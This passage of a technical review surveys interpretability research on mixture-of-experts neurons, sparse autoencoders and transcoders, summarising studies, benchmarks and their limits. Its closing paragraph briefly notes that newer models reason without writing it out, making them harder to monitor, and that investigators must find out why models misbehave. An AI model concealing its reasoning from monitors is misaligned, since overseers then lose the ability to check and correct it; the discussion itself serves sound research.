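Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 existing language models. They chose 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code, and trained simple classifiers to detect each concept using 1 to 64 neurons. If a classifier does well with one neuron, that neuron tracks the concept closely.

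In models with similar numbers of active parameters, single neurons in experts did consistently better than single neurons in dense layers, and often did nearly as well as larger groups of neurons. Results were best for models that use a small share of their experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts, did better than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%.

When the two models have similar numbers of active parameters, the expert model has many more neurons in total than the dense one. To check whether size explains the expert model's advantage, Herbst and colleagues compared the expert model OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense model OLMo-7B, which has about the same total number of parameters and seven times as many active ones. OLMoE still did better, so its advantage doesn't come from size alone. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) reports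 a similar advantage for features related to personalization, again at similar active parameters and with only one neuron.

The test favours experts, though. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues used the best expert in the best layer, which gives a model with many experts many more chances of a high score. They also tested an expert's neurons only on tokens that the router had sent to it. The score therefore partly reflects the router's selection, although the restriction makes sense for a running model, where the neurons never receive other tokens. It could also unbalance the samples. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert show the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.95 out of 1.

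A larger problem is that the test checks only whether a concept has a good neuron, not whether that neuron also responds to other concepts. Herbst and colleagues think some superposition probably remains.

### Expert models designed to be interpretable

A few groups have designed mixture-of-experts models to make their parts easier to interpret. Yang and colleagues built MoE-X by making two changes to an ordinary mixture of experts. The experts use ReLU, which sets many neurons' outputs to exactly zero, and the router tends to select experts in which few neurons will fire.

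The router scores each expert using the average and spread of its incoming weights, because counting the firing neurons directly would mean running every expert. It treats the weights as random draws from a normal distribution and estimates how likely a neuron's weighted sum is to be positive. This takes two short calculations per expert. The scores' correlation with the true number of firing neurons was stronger than −0.95.

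The models were trained on written records of chess games, where the board position provides known features. Coverage is the best F1 score that any single neuron achieves in detecting a property of the board, averaged over many properties. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together reveal the position. All the models had the same number of active parameters.

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
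|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| PEER, one neuron per expert | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, better of two versions | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Ordinary experts already achieve almost all of the gain in coverage. Most of the further gain in reconstruction comes from ReLU, since ReLU experts with a standard router reach 0.829. The models with eight experts also store four times as many neurons as the dense model, and in preliminary tests, widening a dense layer raised coverage too. So some of the improvement probably comes from having more neurons to choose from.

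PEER comes closest to a network that switches on neurons individually, but it scored below the dense GELU model. Yang and colleagues suspect the cause is its row and column keys, which tie the routing scores of different neurons together. If so, the keys that reduce the computation needed for the search also keep the neurons from specialising independently.

MoE-X was also trained on ordinary text, but without matching the dense model's budget. The smaller version had 180 million active parameters, and the dense GPT-2 model had 124 million. A language model described 1,000 randomly chosen neurons and then used the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. The smaller MoE-X's neurons were about as predictable as the units of a sparse autoencoder, a wide auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. The larger version's neurons were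 more predictable.

### Hundreds of thousands of experts

Monet has 262,144 experts in every layer and avoids PEER's storage problem by assembling them from parts. In one version, Park and colleagues train 512 first halves, which turn the token's vector into neuron activations, and 512 second halves, which turn those activations into an output. Any first half can be combined with any second half, so the 1,024 halves make 262,144 experts.

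The Monet paper compares its models with dense Llama models that have roughly the same total number of parameters. The largest Monet has 4.1 billion and the largest Llama 3.8 billion. At that size, the better version of Monet averaged 51.1% on eight benchmarks without worked examples, and Llama averaged 52.0%.

Park and colleagues judged monosemanticity by looking at examples and by deleting experts. One expert responded to the names of US states. Another handled "Bay" in "Bay Area", and a different one handled it in "Bayesian". In a version trained on code, deleting the experts for one of six programming languages lowered the success rate in that language by 9 to 31 percentage points, and lowered it in the other languages by less than 2 points on average.

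But a specialised expert in Monet doesn't necessarily have specialised neurons, because its neurons belong to its first half, which 512 experts share. Monet also computes all the first halves for every token, because this is more efficient than routing tokens to so many overlapping experts. Its results show that fine-grained experts can perform nearly as well as dense layers of similar total size, but it doesn't save computation by skipping inactive neurons.

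The same distinction applies to the Mixture of Decoders, which *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) fitted to layers of trained models. The paper gave it the same total number of parameters as transcoders, which are wide layers of sparsely active neurons that imitate an existing layer, and measured specialisation with probing and steering tasks. In the language model Llama-3.2-3B, each replacement layer has up to 86,015 experts. All of them use the same densely active neurons and differ only in how they rescale the layer's output. To select experts, the layer computes a score for every one, which by itself takes about 3.5 times the arithmetic of the original layer.

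Using more experts seems to make each one more specific. In the image models of *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), one expert in a model with 32 handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. A measure of how many unrelated classes each expert handled fell steadily as the number of experts rose to 1,024. This measure applies to whole experts, so it doesn't show whether the neurons inside them also become more specific.

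### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

Conversely, an expert that does many things can contain specialised neurons. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output in six models. They used nine groups of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, most of them in two formats. The 6.25% of neurons that contributed most overlapped by 58 to 74% between two samples from the same group, and by 15 to 24% between samples from different groups.

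Neurons that were important to only one group were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also served other groups, so an expert's label doesn't reliably indicate what its neurons do. A neuron that matters only for medicine isn't necessarily monosemantic either, because medicine includes thousands of features.

### Why unrelated features may share an expert

The router can be polysemantic, sending unrelated kinds of token to the same expert. For each expert, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would send it a token. They sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had a single theme, its 20 features would fall into one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 17. The average was about 11 groups per expert in both OLMoE and another model, gpt-oss-20b.

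Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect this: an expert has a limited number of neurons, and features that share neurons interfere least if they rarely occur together. Medical terms often appear with other medical terms but seldom with chess notation, so an expert that handles some of each can reuse its neurons with little interference. If this is right, routing reduces the pressure to share neurons across the whole layer but makes sharing easier within an expert.

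The second reason is that training commonly includes a penalty for uneven use of the experts. A single text is mostly about one subject. If a training batch contains few texts, the network can use all experts evenly only by spreading each subject over many of them, so each expert ends up handling parts of many subjects.

Herbst and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about experts. They had a language model label experts in three models, including OLMoE, and most labels scored above 0.8 when another language model used them to recognise texts that activate the expert. Lasy and colleagues used a different test and got an average of 0.60 for OLMoE. The scores may differ because Herbst and colleagues based their labels on the 20 texts to which each expert contributed most. As with SoLU neurons, strong activations may share a theme that weaker ones lack.

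Context affects routing. In a model with 1,024 experts per layer, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found that 86% of the experts chosen for "bank" differed between texts about rivers and texts about finance. But in the last layer, the router's probabilities were as spread out as if it were choosing evenly among about 137 experts, so no single expert identified the meaning.

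Ye and colleagues argue that a token's path through the experts in successive layers is easier to interpret than any single expert. In gpt-oss-20b, they grouped tokens that had the same top expert in each of nine consecutive layers. Tokens in a group tended to have related meanings, even across languages. For example, English and Chinese words for "overseas" followed the same path. Following paths may be a good way to study a model, but it doesn't provide the list of features that makes one-feature-per-neuron networks attractive. There are too many paths to list, since 32 experts per layer allow about 35 trillion through nine layers.

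### The vector that all experts share

All the experts read from and write to the residual stream, the vector that carries information from layer to layer. Features would overlap in that vector even if every neuron in every expert were monosemantic. The neurons can stay monosemantic despite this overlap, as they do in the AND network with a narrow linear step.

The overlap may matter more for the router. A router for 128 experts chooses among them using only 128 weighted sums of the vector's entries, and Ye and colleagues point out that anything those sums miss can't influence the choice. If thousands of features affect routing, they overlap even more in these sums than in the full vector. Interference usually causes a small error in an ordinary neuron's output, which later layers can correct, but it may make the router leave out the expert containing a neuron needed for the token, and that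 neuron then contributes nothing.

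## Wide replacements fitted to models already trained

Researchers can also leave a trained model unchanged and fit a wide, sparsely active network to part of it. If the trained model is a noisy simulation of a wider, cleaner network, as Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022, this method might recover that network from the model's activations. It doesn't require a list of features in advance, unlike the construction with one neuron per known feature.

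### How the replacements learn

A sparse autoencoder has one hidden layer with a very large number of neurons, or units. Researchers run the model on a lot of text, record the activations x at one point, and train the autoencoder to rewrite x as a sum of a few learned directions:

u = ReLU(Ax + b)

x̂ = Bu + c

The matrix A gives each unit a value, and each column of B is the direction that one unit adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises |x − x̂|² + λ · (sum of u). The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity, so most units stay at zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues point out that the squared error avoids the problem in their four-feature example, where training on next-token prediction favoured a polysemantic neuron.

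An autoencoder can exactly reconstruct the shared neuron h = f₁ − f₂ from the first section with two units, ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), whose directions are +1 and −1. Each unit carries one feature, but when both features are present, h is 0 and neither unit fires. Even a perfect autoencoder can recover only what the layer still contains, and it also copies the interference between features.

An autoencoder also leaves the original neurons to do the computing, so it provides a list of candidate features but not a wider layer that could replace them. A transcoder comes closer to supporting the existence claim, because a trained transcoder can replace a feed-forward layer, and its units then become the neurons of a wider network. It uses the same two formulas, but x is the layer's input, and training compares x̂ with the layer's output. In 2024, *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*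 trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as autoencoders.

Researchers test either kind by running the model on new text, replacing the original numbers with the copy's output, letting the rest of the model continue, and measuring how much worse the model's predictions get.

### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

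In 2023, Bricken and colleagues fitted autoencoders to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. An autoencoder with 4,096 units kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the neurons provide. One with 131,072 units, or 256 per neuron, kept 94.5%.

The units were also much easier to interpret than the neurons. One of the researchers rated both without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis, and 12 for units, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. One unit responded to Arabic script, while the most similar neuron fired for a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens on which this unit fired strongly, but only 25% of those on which it barely fired.

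Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. Their autoencoders read the residual stream halfway through the model and had about 1, 4 and 34 million units. On average, fewer than 300 units fired on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The familiar figure of 34 million features includes the 65% of units that never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, and excluding them leaves about 12 million. Templeton and colleagues thought their list was probably still orders of magnitude short of complete.

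A few weeks later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, described an autoencoder with 16 million units for GPT-4. They kept only the k most active units on each token and set the rest to zero, instead of penalising activity. With some further changes, only 7% of the units were dead.

Substituting this autoencoder's output into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on another common measure, which compares this increase in loss with the increase from setting all the activations to zero, which ruins the predictions completely. If the original loss is 2 and the loss with zeros is 12, a score of 98.2% means a loss of 2.18 with the autoencoder. A good model needs a great deal of extra training to lower its loss by even that much.

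Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Leo Gao agreed that lost compute is the better measure, while Neel Nanda cautioned that converting to compute depends on a scaling curve that is hard to find for most models.

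### Error that more units do not remove

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 autoencoders, where error means the fraction of variance left unexplained, n is the number of units and k the number allowed to fire:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Only the first term depends on n. With k = 128, the formula gives an error of 0.28 for a million units and 0.23 for 16 million. With unlimited units the first term vanishes, but an error of 0.18 remains. This limit is an extrapolation, and allowing more units to fire would lower it. Still, the result suggests that extra width alone won't make this kind of copy exact.

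Gao and colleagues suggest that the remaining error could be unstructured noise, or structure that a sparse sum of directions can't capture. If trained networks are noisy simulations, discarding noise would be an advantage. But substituting the autoencoder's output worsens GPT-4's predictions as much as cutting its training compute by 90%, so at least some of what the autoencoder misses must be useful to the model.

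The error also depends on the size of the model. Within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed more units to reach the same error with the same k, and their error fell more slowly as the number of units grew.

### Replacing every layer at once

A complete wide network needs a replacement for every feed-forward layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such a network with a cross-layer transcoder. Each unit reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output at that layer and every later one. They trained versions with up to 10 million units for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

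In the 18-layer model, the replacement covered all the feed-forward layers and left attention unchanged. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens don't inflate this figure. One cause of the mismatch is that errors compound. The replacement layers were trained on the original model's activations, but in the full replacement each layer receives inputs that earlier layers have already distorted.

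To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and hold the attention patterns fixed. The result matches the original model exactly, but it can't work without the original, because they get the corrections by running the original on that prompt.

Full replacement on varied text has apparently not improved much. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the survey from November 2026, still gives about 50%. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched 98.7% of tokens, but this test was much narrower, using 50 prompts for each stage of a memory task.

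Training such replacements has become easier. The software library *CLT-Forge* (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 units per layer for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. Its transcoders explain about 70 to 80% of the variance. The Llama transcoder has about 20 billion weights, roughly 16 times as many as the whole model. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, so the transcoder has about a million units. Each unit has one incoming vector of 2,048 weights and, on average, 8.5 outgoing vectors of the same length, because a unit in the first layer writes to all 16 layers and a unit in the last layer writes to only one.

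Writing to several layers also allows shortcuts. Suppose the original model computes a feature in one layer and uses it to compute another in the next. A cross-layer unit can produce both outputs directly, so the second layer needs no active unit. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrated this in a small logical network with a known circuit and found that common sparsity penalties encourage it. Such shortcuts don't affect the weaker existence claim, but they are a problem for anyone using the replacement to learn how the original works.

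### What 16 million units would cost

OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4, so this example assumes a model whose residual stream has 4,096 entries. An ordinary feed-forward layer in this model has 16,384 neurons, each with 4,096 incoming and 4,096 outgoing weights, so the layer has 8 × 4,096², or about 134 million, weights. In the example, a transcoder with 16 million units, of which 128 fire on each token, replaces this layer.

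| Budget for one layer | Ordinary layer | 16 million units | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 16,384 | 16 million | about 980 |
| Weights | 134 million | 131 billion | about 980 |
| Dense compute per token, in operations | 268 million | 262 billion | about 980 |
| Compute if only the output side skips silent units | 268 million | 131 billion | about 490 |
| Active compute | 268 million | 2.1 million | about 1/128 |

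For the ordinary layer, the last two rows assume that every neuron is active. At two bytes per weight, the replacement takes 262 gigabytes, compared with 0.27 for the original layer. The
 network can achieve the figure in the final row only if it can find the 128 active units with almost no computation, a problem that mixture-of-experts models try to solve.

The factor of 980 applies to a dictionary with a particular number of units. It is not an estimate of the widening factor in the 2022 argument, which could be much lower or higher.

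It might be lower partly because GPT-4's autoencoder read the residual stream, which accumulates features from all the layers before it. A feed-forward layer needs neurons only for the features it computes itself. If 32 layers had contributed equally to the 16 million features, each would need 500,000 neurons, about 31 times the original width. The number of nonzero weights could fall much further, since autoencoder training penalises active units but not connections. A dedicated AND neuron needs three nonzero weights, while each unit in the table has 8,192.

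On the other hand, 16 million units were not enough to preserve GPT-4's performance, and Templeton and colleagues, who used a similar number of working units on a different model, believed they had missed most of its features. Both considerations are serious, and nobody knows which outweighs the other.

### How many features there are

The number of units isn't a direct count of the features, because wider dictionaries divide features more finely. Bricken and colleagues' 512-unit autoencoder had one unit for base64 text. Their 4,096-unit autoencoder had three, which responded to letters, to digits, and to base64 strings that encode readable text. Their 16,384-unit autoencoder had many more. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred units that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

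Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would find a complete set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. However, nothing in the reconstruction objective would stop those features from splitting further. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active unit at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a unit for each possible value. Such an autoencoder would be uninteresting for the same reason as a lookup network.

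Another way to count features is to repeat the training with different random starting weights. If the model contains a definite list of features, separate runs should find the same ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open language model from Google. They counted a unit as reproducible if the other run contained a unit with similar incoming and outgoing weights (cosine similarity above 0.7 for both).

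| Units in the transcoder | Reproducible units | Share of all units | Share of all activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 30% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 25% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 22% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 14% |

The original layer has 10,240 neurons. It needs about twice as many if only the 22,000 reproducible units are real features, and about 100 times as many if every unit in the widest transcoder is one. A layer with only the reproducible units would not work, though, because they account for only 14% of the activity, and most of the copying depends on units that another run would not find.

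The way the objective is optimised may explain part of this. In one version of the training procedure, many units stayed close to their random starting directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski then started the units at directions taken from the model's own neurons. The share of units whose incoming weights resembled those of a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Very different dictionaries can therefore copy a layer about equally well, so a low loss doesn't show that a dictionary is the right one.

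### Units that copy neurons

About half of the 22,000 reproducible units were near copies of single neurons, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such copies in 13 public transcoders. The copies made up a minority of the units but often accounted for around half the activity in late layers. In the Gemma 3 4B layer, a typical copy fired about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same contexts.

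In late layers, much of what a wide replacement learns consists of the original neurons with some of their activations removed. This counts somewhat against the idea that the replacement untangles those neurons, and it fits Cammarata's estimate that most neurons have one main meaning. The strongest activations of neurons were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder units, but neurons were harder to interpret on examples from the whole range of activations, where their other meanings appear.

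Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement without any extra neurons. They kept only the strongest neuron activations on each token and trained one additional matrix to adjust the layer's output. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original's with this replacement than with transcoders, although the replacement copied the layer's output less accurately. Without the additional matrix, it did worse on both measures, as Ameisen and colleagues had found. Some of the detail that transcoders reproduce seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

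Wide replacements find features that single neurons lack. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of them, the best-matching transcoder unit fired on the phrase in its strongest example, while neurons did so for almost none. When the model translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active, and the transcoder combined neurons into a unit that responded only to "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such features. Their main results rely on automatic scores and cover dense models with up to 27 billion parameters, so they may not hold for the largest models, most of which are mixture-of-experts models.

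### Good scores from nearly random directions

A unit can be easy to describe even if the model doesn't use it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the usual scores distinguish units the model uses from units that are only easy to describe. They trained some autoencoders normally and forced others to keep every outgoing direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. If high scores require the model's true features, the restricted autoencoders should score much worse.

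| Score | Normal training | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one unit | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restriction still leaves considerable room for learning. A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37°, so a direction can include a learned part three quarters as long as its random part. Random directions kept fixed throughout training explained only 58% of the variance. Learning clearly helps the autoencoder reconstruct activations, but the other scores can't be used to confirm that its directions are the model's features, because with tens of thousands of units, some will match almost any concept by chance.

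*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found a similar problem in transformers with random weights. Autoencoders fitted to them could get interpretability scores close to those for trained models. People may be better at telling the two apart by close inspection. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled their transformer's weights and fitted a new autoencoder, they found many units for single tokens but couldn't make much sense of the rest.

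### What a failed search can establish

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They invented 3,200 features, gave each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and added up about 20 at a time to make artificial activations. They then trained four common types of autoencoder on these activations, each with exactly 3,200 units and the correct average number active.

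When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. If language models also have a long tail of rare features, a replacement could achieve good reconstruction and still miss most of them.

The data were built from a list of 3,200 features, and the autoencoders still missed most of them. The same could be happening in language models, so failing to recover a list of features is not evidence that none exists. When every feature was equally common, the type of autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of units active on each input recovered 99.9% of the features, while the other three types again recovered almost none. Success depended on the training method, even though the correct answer was always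 attainable. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the approach.

The other problems don't count directly against the existence claim either. A copy can be inaccurate because it is too small or poorly trained, or because a single layer of units can't express what the original layer contains. Disagreement between runs shows that the objective has many solutions, some of which could still be good one-feature-per-neuron networks. But because of these problems, nobody can show that a wide replacement of a large model has found the right features and performs as well as the original, which would have been the best evidence for the claim.

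The groups that might have produced such evidence have changed direction. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team, which produced the replacements for Claude, announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. This proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

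Lindsey's reasons are largely about urgency. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from the outside, and investigators need to find out why models have misbehaved. These reasons make it less likely that these teams will build a complete wide replacement soon, though they don't imply that building one is impossible.
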